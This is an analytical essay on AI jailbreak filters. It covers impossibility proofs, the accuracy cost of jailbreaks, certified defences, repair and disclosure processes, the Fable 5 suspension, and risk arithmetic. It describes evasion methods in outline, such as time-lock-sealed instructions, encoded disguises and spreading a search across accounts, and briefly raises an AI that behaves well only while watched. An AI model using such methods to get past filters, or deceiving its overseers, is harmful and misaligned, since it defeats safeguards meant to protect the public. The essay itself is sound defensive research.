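Filters usually use a small fraction of the computing power of the model they guard. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this difference can make reliable filtering impossible. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which cryptographically seal a message so that the recipient can read it only after a set amount of computation. Using many machines at once does not speed this up.

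If time-lock puzzles exist, as cryptographers generally believe, then for some models no sufficiently fast filter can separate harmful prompts from innocent ones. In the proof, an attacker seals a harmful instruction in such a puzzle, which takes a set amount of computation to open. The model can do enough computation to open the message and follow the instruction, but a filter that has to be much faster cannot. The sealed message also looks exactly like an ordinary prompt, so the filter cannot block it for looking strange.

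The proof establishes this only for some models. The model it uses looks for sealed messages in its prompts, opens them and follows their instructions. Ball and colleagues admit that this may seem contrived, but reply that weaknesses that seemed contrived have caused real harm before. In 2016 a thief stole more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that experts had regarded as a theoretical curiosity.

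A milder version of the problem already exists. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models, 19 of which disguised the text with a code. Claude Opus 4.5 could read several of the disguises that the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could not. Cunningham and colleagues built the stronger classifier in one of their cascades from Haiku 4.5, so a filter of this kind may well guard a model that can read messages the filter cannot.

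But most of the 28 jailbreaks almost never got past Anthropic's current classifier. A likely reason is that scrambled text looks suspicious even to a filter that cannot read it. Most real disguises are conspicuous, unlike the undetectable one in the proof.

Ball and colleagues conclude that no filter outside the model can make it safe. This goes further than their theorem, which shows that such filters fail for certain models but doesn't show that Claude or ChatGPT is one of them. The theorem also doesn't cover probes, because they read the model's internal state, or offline monitors that use as much computation as the model, so it leaves open whether either works.

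A separate theorem in the same paper covers filters that check the model's output, including filters with more computing power than the model. It applies when neither the filter nor the model can work out from the text whether an answer will do harm. It might apply to a complex business plan with hidden consequences, but it does not apply to step-by-step instructions for making a known poison, because a chemist can recognise them.

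### What the proofs leave out

These papers rule out a perfect filter under certain conditions, but they do not show how long an attacker will need to defeat one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible prompts of 100 tokens. A proof that at least one of them defeats a filter holds whether an attacker needs ten minutes or 10,000 hours to find it. Wolf and colleagues come closest to estimating effort, but their formula gives the length of a prompt, not the time it takes to find one.

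The proofs also assume that an answer that gets past the filter is as good as any other, but real jailbreaks can make a model much worse at its task. Cunningham and colleagues found that two attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. These scores understate the damage because the test is multiple choice with four options, so guessing alone would score 25%. If the model guessed whenever it didn't know, it knew 66% of the answers without an attack, but only 10% and 32% under the two attacks. The first attack therefore removed about 85% of the model's ability on this test. A novice who needs a long series of correct answers would get little from such a jailbreak.

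In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this loss and measured it for eight kinds of attack. Few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon are correct, so the team trained or instructed models to refuse harmless questions about mathematics and biology, whose answers anyone can check. They then jailbroke the models and compared their accuracy with that of the original models. The tax is the share of the original accuracy lost after the attack, counting only the questions the model doesn't refuse. If the original model gets 80% right and the jailbroken one gets 40%, the tax is 50%.

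Some attacks reduce a model's accuracy on mathematics by as much as 92%, while others barely reduce it. Even attacks that get past the refusals equally often can differ widely in how much accuracy they lose. An attacker who can choose between methods will look for one that preserves accuracy, so the average loss across many attacks overstates the protection.

The newest results are worse for defenders. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much accuracy jailbroken models lose on five multiple-choice tests of biology and other science. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of posing the questions and kept the best score, as a careful attacker would. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, set to reason for as long as it could, lost only 7.7%. More capable models cope better with complicated instructions and have more ability left to answer the question.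 Anthropic has since released stronger models, and if the trend continues, they will lose even less.

An average loss of 7.7% may still matter in a long project. If an attack lowers the chance of a correct answer by 7.7% at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten right falls by 55%. The loss is also larger on harder reasoning. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond but 12% on a test that mostly required recalling facts about biology. In a preliminary experiment in which the model acted as an agent, a subset of the jailbreaks lowered the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%.

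However, the most effective attack in the study was also one of the least damaging to the model's answers. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack that AISI reported in February 2026, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. Over ten steps, that would lower the chance of getting every step right by 18%. On the three models that Anthropic protects with its classifiers, the attack got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past the filter. Versions of the attack that were better at evading the classifier did no more damage to the answers.

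These percentages are rough because they come from only 25 requests, and multiple-choice tests are an imperfect substitute for testing the help a weapon-maker would need. But the study makes the older figures much less reassuring. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not rely on jailbreaks making a model much less capable when they write safety cases, the documents in which they argue that a system is safe enough to release. Claude Opus 4's low scores came from two attacks on an older model, and an attacker today can do much better.

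### What a certified defence proves

Some researchers have looked for filters that provably resist certain attacks. A certified defence guarantees that no change of a specified kind, up to a specified size, can defeat it, even if the attack within those limits has not been invented yet. No amount of red teaming can provide that guarantee.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) describes a defence called *erase-and-check*. It targets automated attacks that add a string of odd-looking tokens to a harmful request. The defence deletes tokens one at a time from the end of the prompt, and runs an ordinary filter on the full prompt and each shortened version. If the filter flags any version, the service blocks the prompt. For example, if the defence deletes up to 20 tokens, an attacker who adds 20 or fewer to the end of a request can't get it past a filter that would flag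 the request alone, because one of the 21 versions checked is the original request.

The proof applies only when the filter catches the original request, so the certificate would guarantee nothing for the many softly worded requests that Karne's monitors missed.

The defence also takes much more computation when the added tokens can be anywhere in the prompt. To undo up to three additions in a 100-token prompt, it would have to check 166,751 versions. Each check is also another chance of a false positive. When set up for the simplest kind of attack, with up to 20 deletions, the defence passed 97% of harmless prompts. The 3% it blocked is about 60 times the refusal rate of Anthropic's production system, although the two figures come from different sets of prompts.

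SmoothLLM, a smoothing defence, makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each and goes with the majority of the results. It works well if the attack depends on an exact string of characters that random changes will break. In the proof in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the defence holds if at least half of the copies fail to jailbreak the model. If each of ten copies has an 80% chance of failing, the defence holds 99.4% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, it holds 37% of the time, and using 100 copies lowers this to about 3%.

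The proof calculates the chance that a copy fails by assuming that an attack always stops working once a certain number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) argues that this rarely holds. In its experiments, the success rate of attacks fell as more characters changed but did not suddenly drop to zero. The paper therefore replaces the assumption with a small remaining chance of success, which it estimates from known attacks. This makes the certificate more realistic but weaker, because an attacker with a new method may have a much higher chance of success than the estimate.

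Newer defences change whole tokens instead of characters. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026), Cheng, Yang and colleagues remove random parts of the prompt from each copy and train the model to handle what is left. In tests on Llama-3, this cut the success rate of one family of automated attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%, and the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) describes a smoothing defence that also works on closed models, because it needs no access to their internals.

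A guarantee based on removing tokens holds only if the attacker changes few tokens. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a prompt has 100 tokens and every copy keeps a random 20. If an attacker has changed three tokens, about 51% of the copies will contain none of the changes, so a majority still gives the result the original prompt would have given. If the attacker has changed 20 tokens, only 0.7% of the copies will be free of changes, and the guarantee no longer holds, although the defence may still work.

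A certificate of this kind covers all of the about 2 × 10^19 ways to replace three tokens in a 100-token prompt, given a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. But it may not cover an ordinary paraphrase, which can change nearly every token and keep the meaning. Angell and colleagues found that such a paraphrase can also be far more effective than the original request. Certified defences are therefore most useful against automated attacks that add or alter a few tokens. To certify a filter against rewording, a developer would need a precise rule, which nobody has, for deciding whether two prompts are requests for the same thing.

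## Can developers repair failures before they do harm?

Neither training nor proof has produced a filter without gaps, so developers also try to notice each break early and close the gap before many people can use it.

Developers must first notice that someone is probing the filter, usually because an account keeps triggering blocks. They find such accounts through offline review, which requires stored conversations. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days so that it can study and block jailbreaks, although the policy has real drawbacks for its relationships with customers.

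The developer then has to confirm the failure by reproducing it. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends also trying variants of the attack and running it on other companies' models. The results help the developer judge how severe the failure is, and therefore how urgently it needs repair.

A developer can make a crude repair within hours by lowering the blocking threshold or sending a whole subject to a weaker model, but harmless users then lose access too. A precise repair takes longer because the team has to collect examples of the attack, generate similar ones and retrain the classifier. Before release, the team should run the new filter on ordinary traffic to count false positives, and on old attacks to check that the change has not reopened a gap.

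Finally, the developer can close the accounts that used the jailbreak and warn others. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

### Exposure

The harm a jailbreak can do depends on its exposure, which is the time from its first discovery by anyone to its repair, multiplied by the rate of harmful use. That discovery may come long before the developer learns of the jailbreak.

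Suppose someone finds a jailbreak on day 0 and shares it with a small private group, which uses it to get five harmful answers a day. The developer notices on day 20 and finishes the repair on day 30, by which time the group has 150 harmful answers. Repairing the filter in five days instead of ten would reduce this to 125. Noticing the jailbreak on day 10 instead of day 20, with the same ten-day repair, would reduce it to 100.

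If a member of the group posts the method publicly on day 20 and use rises to 200 answers a day, the exposure becomes 20 × 5 + 10 × 200, or 2,100. Finishing the repair five days sooner would then prevent 1,000 harmful answers instead of 25. A crude filter added within a day of the post would limit the total to 300, which may justify blocking many harmless requests until the precise repair is ready.

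A repair cannot take back answers that people already have, so its value depends on what the attacker is trying to do. If a novice needs months of help with a biological weapon, a repair on day 30 may still stall the project, but a hacker who needs only one working piece of code can get it on the first day. Even the novice could use a universal jailbreak to ask every question on a list in one evening, but would probably have new questions later.

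### Who benefits from the delay

A long search gives the defender more chances to notice it. Suppose a company reviews any account after 50 blocked requests, and an attack needs 10,000 of them. An attacker using one account would reach the limit after 0.5% of the search. If the attacker spread the search evenly over 1,000 accounts, each would have only ten blocked requests, no more than the innocent biologist had in the earlier example. The company would then have to connect the accounts by other means, such as payment details or similar wording.

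Some searches are also short. According to CNAS, AISI needed no more than six hours in April 2026 to produce a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If a criminal had done the same, OpenAI would have had at most six hours to notice the search before it succeeded.

Once attackers have found a working jailbreak, they leave little evidence for the developer to detect. People who copy the jailbreak may never trigger a block, because it works by getting a low score from the filter. The developer then depends on slower monitors or on someone reporting the method, and malicious groups have no reason to report theirs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

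Some jailbreaks work on several companies' models, so an attacker can develop one on a product with little monitoring and use it on a better-defended product once it works. The attacker can also stay with the weaker product if its model is capable enough, in which case a fast repair to the better-defended product prevents little harm.

### Whether a repair stops the next variant

A repair would do little good if changing a few words brought the jailbreak back. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well repairs hold up against such changes. For each of six known types of attack, they gave the defence as few as one successful example. A language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations per type, aimed at different harmful requests, and the team used these to repair the defence in five ways.

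The best method retrained a classifier that checks requests. Averaged over three guarded models, it cut the success rate of the attacks it had seen by 99.6%. The researchers also prepared a variant of each attack that the defence had not seen, for example with a different disguise or more steps, and the method cut the success rate of these variants by 93.6%.

The difference between these percentages matters to a persistent attacker. If an attack originally worked half the time (a hypothetical rate), it would work 0.2% of the time after the repair, or once in 500 attempts on average, while the variant would work 3.2% of the time, or about once in 31.

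In another method, a language model wrote text patterns for the filter to block. This also made the original attacks succeed less than one-fifteenth as often after one example, but it did much worse on the variants. Retraining only slightly increased refusals of harmless requests, partly because the team adjusted the threshold to keep the refusal rate steady. The increase could be larger on other traffic, because the new classifier had also trained on harmless conversations from the same collection that the team used to measure refusals.

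Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak after it happens, which is often the hardest part of the cycle. They also chose the variants themselves, whereas an adaptive attacker would study the repaired filter and design the next variant to get past it.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is less direct and comes mostly from products. Anthropic left its filter unchanged throughout the public test of February 2025, so the test showed how quickly attackers learn but not whether repairs can keep up. The exchange classifier Anthropic described in 2026 was partly a repair, built to counter two known ways around its older filters. Attackers found one universal jailbreak for it, fewer than for the older filters.

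FAR.AI failed to break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol with its toolkit, which gives some reason to think that defences can cover many variants of known attacks. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that by early August 2026 a universal jailbreak had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. A filter that blocks recombinations of old methods can apparently still fail against a new one. FAR.AI did not test the same product before and after a repair, so its results do not show how much any single repair contributed.

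### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity, and the more heavily safeguarded Fable 5 went to the public. Fable 5's filter was meant to block the model's most dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic had doubled the staff working on this problem in the month before launch.

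Outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards, and Anthropic said none had found a universal jailbreak. CNAS, citing Anthropic's safety document, adds that AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Both accounts can be true if AISI's jailbreak was too narrow to count as universal.

Within days of the release, the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past the filter. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities, software flaws that an attacker could use. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

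On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using both models, inside or outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. CNAS describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model.

The government considered the bypass a danger to national security. According to Fortune (2026), officials said it unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. They also thought Anthropic had been too slow to act. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said the government had acted reluctantly and wanted to lift the restriction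 once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source familiar with the government's thinking said the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the bypass or pause access.

Anthropic replied that the bypass had reached only routine defensive work. On 12 June it said that the government's letter gave no details of the concern and that the demonstration it had seen involved a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Later it gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

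Anthropic also argued that Fable 5's filter deliberately blocks more than it needs to. As a precaution, the filter blocks requests that are probably harmless but close to dangerous ones, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. In Anthropic's view, the Amazon researchers got requests within this margin past the filter but did not reach the dangerous abilities it is meant to block.

Katie Moussouris, an outside security expert who runs Luta Security and read the report, largely agreed. She told the Washington Examiner (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026) that the researchers had used only known flaws and flaws they had planted themselves. She called the order a regulatory overreaction and said that defenders need to use AI models in exactly this way.

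The published evidence supports Anthropic's claim that the demonstrated results gave attackers nothing new, but it is less clear about what else the bypass could have done. If researchers test a method only on flaws that weaker models can also find, they cannot tell whether it would let Fable 5 find harder ones. The government was concerned about a model whose abilities exceeded those of its competitors. One official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

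"Routine" is also an awkward description of the demonstration code. In its July 2026 explanation of the filter, Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities it expects to block, and says that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Haiku 4.5 could write the same code, which is a good reason to think this failure did little harm, but the filter seems to have let through something it was supposed to stop.

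Even if the government was right to want a repair, withdrawing the whole product was a disruptive way to get one. It eliminated the exposure, but it also ended all legitimate use of a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Redirecting all vulnerability-finding requests to a weaker model for two weeks might have provided most of the same protection. Anthropic warned that withdrawing models over any narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) noted that perfect resistance may be impossible. A government that demanded it would therefore have no obvious point at which to let a model return.

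The dispute ended after Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. On 26 June the government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again, on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Fable 5 returned to the public. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. It also says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both are extraordinarily strong. This account of CAISI's view comes from Anthropic, not from a published CAISI evaluation.

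The 99% figure shows that a developer can close a specific, known gap within weeks. Anthropic does not say how many cases it tested; by the 3/n rule, supporting a rate above 99% would take about 300 attempts without a failure. A 1% failure rate could also matter if a user can keep trying, although the developer might ban the account before the hundredth attempt.

The figure does not cover variants. In the 2024 experiment, 6.4% of successful variants survived the repair, compared with 0.4% of successful original attacks, a ratio of 16 to 1. If the same ratio held for Fable 5, which nobody has shown, a repair that missed 1% of attacks using the original technique would miss 16% of attacks using its variants.

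The 99% figure also doesn't measure the effect on other users. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no number. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. Within days of the return, some users complained about tighter restrictions on coding and blocked questions about basic biology, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026), a DeepLearning.AI article that discloses a tie to Amazon's board. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could stop the technique without making the model worse at finding bugs and testing patches. If Anthropic was right about the bypass, the repair made a useful product worse to withhold help that people could get from Haiku 4.5.

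### Grading a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide how serious the bypass was. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale, which it had discussed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a similar framework for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores from 0 to 3:

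| Score | What 0 means | What 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | The model is about as capable as it would be without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one specific action or target | It works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | A skilled person must guide the model throughout | A novice can get an automated attack with little effort |
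| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes large sums, special access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity, the last two measure likelihood, and together they give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other scores can change the rating, so a jailbreak that is easy to use and known to everyone will not rank high if it gives attackers no new capability. If a flaw scores zero, the company still handles it under its ordinary policies.

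The framework would have narrowed the dispute over Fable 5 without settling it. On Anthropic's account, the capability gain was 0. If the bypass had given users most of Mythos 5's capabilities, the gain would have been close to 3. The two sides could have tested this by giving the same difficult tasks to the jailbroken Fable 5, to weaker models and to Mythos 5.

The baseline rises as other models improve. Anthropic's draft gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. Scoring jailbreaks this way makes sense for deciding which to repair first, but the scores are a poor measure of total danger. If badly protected models become better at hacking, jailbreaks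 of well-protected ones will score lower, even though attackers have more help than before.

Scores can also change quickly. A jailbreak that only one team knows about may score 0 for ease of discovery, then 3 as soon as someone posts it. A developer that gives it low priority is relying on it to stay private.

A jailbreak can do far more damage when the model controls a company's software than when it can only write text. CNAS would grade whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out as an agent. Microsoft similarly recommends judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, and not by the technique alone, according to Kumari in *Explained* (2026).

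The Forum is collecting comments on the framework until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then. Anthropic has already said that for jailbreaks with the most severe rating, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, it would start deploying temporary protections as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

### Getting reports to developers

Developers can repair a privately discovered jailbreak sooner if the person who found it tells them. Bug bounties encourage this by paying for reports, and each report gives the developer examples to train on. But the routes are patchy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report jailbreaks. (Both writers have a stake in the matter, since Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks himself and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers.)

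Both companies run bounties for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that researchers must apply to join. Participants sign a nondisclosure agreement, and the company grades their reports against criteria they cannot see. After the suspension, Anthropic opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 that anyone can use without signing a nondisclosure agreement. Researchers may tell other affected companies and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme does not pay, and Anthropic has warned that a lack of well-paid channels could tempt people to sell jailbreaks on the black market.

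Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. SpaceXAI directs reports to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. Someone at the company may still have acted on the report, but he had no way to tell.

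Google relies on feedback buttons in its products, which leave no room to describe a jailbreak method. It argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. The 2024 experiment supports them for known kinds of attack, but Google has a point that the underlying weakness, which keeps producing new kinds, needs long-term work. Quick repairs are useful in the meantime, and developers need reports of jailbreaks to begin them.

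Keeping a jailbreak secret until it is repaired is sensible, because publishing it can raise harmful use from a handful of answers a day to hundreds. Anthropic's weapons bounty forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks without permission even after they are repaired. If a jailbreak works on three companies' products and the finder may tell only one company, the other two products remain vulnerable until their developers discover it themselves.

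A company that learns of a vulnerability can warn the others. According to *FMF Information Sharing*, members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks, and the Forum reported in February 2026 that they had done so. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use this channel. They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them by a common standard, alert every affected company and let the finder publish after a limited delay.

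Since 1988, CERT/CC, a coordination centre in the United States, has taken reports of flaws in ordinary software and arranged repairs among the affected companies. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process. FLARE-AI is at an early stage, and developers can choose whether to take part.

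## Is an imperfect filter good enough when a failure could be catastrophic?

Developers can repair known gaps within days or weeks, but attackers keep finding new ones. A developer therefore has to decide whether to offer a model whose filter will sometimes fail. The usual argument for doing so runs:

1. No security measure is perfect.
2. An imperfect filter stops most misuse.
3. Waiting for a perfect filter would forfeit large benefits.
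4. An imperfect filter is therefore good enough.

This argument applies to AI the proverb that the perfect is the enemy of the good. Even developers such as Anthropic accept the first premise, and the second is true of the better filters, at least against known attacks. The problem is the inference from these premises to the conclusion.

### The case for good enough

The security researcher Ravi Sandhu wrote in *Good-Enough Security* (2003) that "good enough always beats perfect." His main example was the cash machine network, which works and which customers are comfortable with, even though fraud is "nonzero but tolerable" and banks fight constantly to contain it. He doubted that security engineers could have designed such a network from scratch, because they would still be debating every conceivable threat.

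The same attitude is common among people who work on jailbreaks. *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, by the advocacy group ARI, recommends making attacks difficult, expensive and risky instead of aiming for perfect protection. In Communications of the ACM's *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, Mrinank Sharma, who led the work on Anthropic's first classifiers, said that the question is how much effort a jailbreak takes, and that enough effort "deters a lot of people".

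Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar make the argument most carefully in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*. They discuss refusal training and similar changes to the model itself, not separate filters, but much of their reasoning applies to filters too. They begin with accidental harms, which the user did not seek, such as a chatbot producing slurs in reply to an innocent question. Training has made these rare enough for companies to sell chatbots to the public. A couple of weeks before ChatGPT came out, Meta had to withdraw its Galactica model within days of its release because it tended to produce biased nonsense.

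Narayanan and colleagues divide people who intend harm into casual misusers and skilled or well-funded attackers. A teenager who wants to bully a classmate uses whatever product is at hand and has neither the time nor the expertise to modify an open model. The company that runs the product can watch for suspicious inputs and close the account. None of these defences is perfect, "but they don't need to be", they write. But a government or a criminal group with a small budget can train its own model or pay someone to strip the safeguards from an open one. They consider the safeguards of commercial models irrelevant to such attackers.

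The essay by Narayanan and colleagues therefore supports relying on an imperfect filter only against accidents and casual misuse. For catastrophic risks, they advise not relying on model alignment at all and instead protecting the likely targets, such as software that attackers might search for flaws. They also compare models to different systems depending on how much harm a failure could do. An ordinary chatbot that produces objectionable text is like a social media site with imperfect moderation, where one missed post usually does little damage. A model with access to someone's email is more like ordinary software, where a single breach can cause irreversible loss.

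### When one failure is too many

In December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, the blogger Scott Alexander made the opposing case on Astral Codex Ten. He expected OpenAI to collect thousands of examples of bad behaviour from the public and train them away one by one. He took Redwood's experiment, in which about 6,000 examples halved the failure rate, as a sign that failures might never reach zero. But he thought OpenAI might approach the usual level of computer security, where intelligence agencies and a few obsessives can break a system and everyone else uses it as intended.

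Patching a filter after each failure would be good enough for a chatbot, and Alexander thought it might work for several more generations of products. He argued that it stops working as soon as there is an AI "where even one failure would be disastrous". Patching depends on failures that the developer can survive and learn from.

Alexander also worried about an AI that hides its intentions, behaves well while its developers are watching and does harm later. That is a different problem, because a filter against hostile users assumes that the danger comes from the person typing. Such a filter could stop every hostile user without making the model itself trustworthy. A model with no hidden aims may still explain how to make a poison to someone who asks in the right way.

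For the filters of 2026, his objection best fits a universal jailbreak, because a single answer that slips through to a novice will seldom be disastrous. A few answers could be enough for a trained scientist, though, a possibility one commenter raises under *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, an Alignment Forum post on containing bioterrorism risk from models that users can jailbreak. The commenter welcomes measures such as checks on customers' identity but doubts that they will hold up indefinitely as attacks become more sophisticated and the number of tolerable failures shrinks. In the long run, the commenter writes, developers may need a more principled solution or may have to refrain from training such models. Someone replies that this might happen only after AI has already transformed the world.

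Cash machines are a poor precedent for two reasons. A bank can refund a stolen withdrawal, and it sees enough small thefts to know soon whether its losses are rising. Suppose a filtered model causes a mass-casualty attack once in 100 years on average. The chance of ten years without an attack would be 90%, but it would still be 37% if the true rate were once in ten years. The developer could therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of ten and have no losses to reveal the mistake. Even when writing about systems with visible losses, Sandhu called deciding what is good enough "the really hard part".

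### Better than no filter, or better than no release?

Whether a filter is good enough also depends on the alternative. A filtered model can be compared with the same model unfiltered, or with the developer withholding the model or its dangerous capabilities. The argument in four premises switches from the first comparison to the second. Stopping most misuse is a reason to prefer a filter to no filter, but it does not show that releasing the filtered model is better than withholding it, because a model that nobody can use causes no misuse.

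A survey of experts happens to give figures for both. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes forecasts from 46 experts in biosecurity or biology and 22 people with strong records in forecasting. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. These are the experts' median answers:

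| Scenario | Chance of such an epidemic in the year |
|---|---|
| Baseline forecast | 0.3% |
| AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards against jailbreaks, closed model weights and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points of annual risk that AI added, or 89%. The remaining risk is a tenth of a percentage point a year above the baseline. If each catastrophe kills at least 100,000 people, that comes to at least 100 expected deaths a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the model benefits everyone else.

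The 0.1-point difference between the two medians is too small to take literally. The package also combines three measures, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement comes from jailbreak safeguards. DNA screening would help even against someone who got past the filter or never used AI. The experts assumed the measures would apply to frontier models generally, but some products today cost only tens of dollars to break.

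### Putting numbers on the argument

Expected harm is the product of the number of attempts, their success rate, the chance that a success causes harm that would not otherwise have happened, and the severity of that harm. In an invented example, users make 1,000 attempts a year, and each success has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an attack. If half of the attempts succeed, the expected number of attacks is 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.001, or 0.5 a year. A filter that cuts the success rate to 1% lowers this to 0.01 a year, or one attack per century on average.

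Suppose also that the model's benefits, in medicine for example, save 200 lives a year. The table compares these with the expected deaths.

| Deaths per attack | Expected deaths a year, no filter | Expected deaths a year, filter | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.1 | Release; the filter prevents about five deaths |
| 1,000 | 500 | 10 | Release only with the filter |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 1,000 | Withhold |

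The filter prevents 98% of the deaths in every row, so the filtered model is always far better than the unfiltered one, but the best choice still changes from row to row. Dividing the 200 lives by the expected number of attacks gives the number of deaths per attack at which release stops being worthwhile, which is 400 without the filter and 20,000 with it. A filter that cuts the expected number of attacks by a factor of 50 can therefore justify releasing a model whose misuse would be at most 50 times as deadly.

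A shared universal jailbreak raises the success rate for everyone at once. If all 1,000 people could copy a method that nearly always works, the expected number of attacks would rise to about one a year. That is a hundred times the figure with the filter and twice the figure without it, because the unfiltered model still refused half of the requests and the jailbreak defeats refusals too. The developer will normally repair the gap within a year. But if the method works for a single month, and attempts are spread evenly over the year, the expected number for that year is 1/12 × 1 + 11/12 × 0.01, or about 0.09. This is nine times the 0.01 the developer was counting on, and a jailbreak that worked for only four days would be enough to double that 0.01.

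That estimate is too high for projects that need many months of help, because fixing the jailbreak would interrupt them, and too low if news of it attracts more people. Either way, a developer who uses only the 1% success rate from a normal week will underestimate the danger.

Multiplying averages can also understate the risk if the most dangerous users are the most likely to get past the filter. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 people are trained scientists with a 9% chance of turning the model's help into an attack, while the other 990 have a chance of 1 in 10,000. The average is still about 1 in 1,000. If the filter stops nearly all of the novices but only half of the scientists, the overall success rate is again 1%, but the expected number of attacks is 0.45 instead of 0.01. With no filter it would be about 1, so the filter prevents only about half of the expected attacks.

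Real estimates suggest the danger is less concentrated than this. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) modelled an epidemic started by one person or a very small group, with help from future AI systems that could coach users through laboratory work and attack planning, with no further safeguards. In his central estimates, the number of people in the world who could engineer a virus rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. Expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

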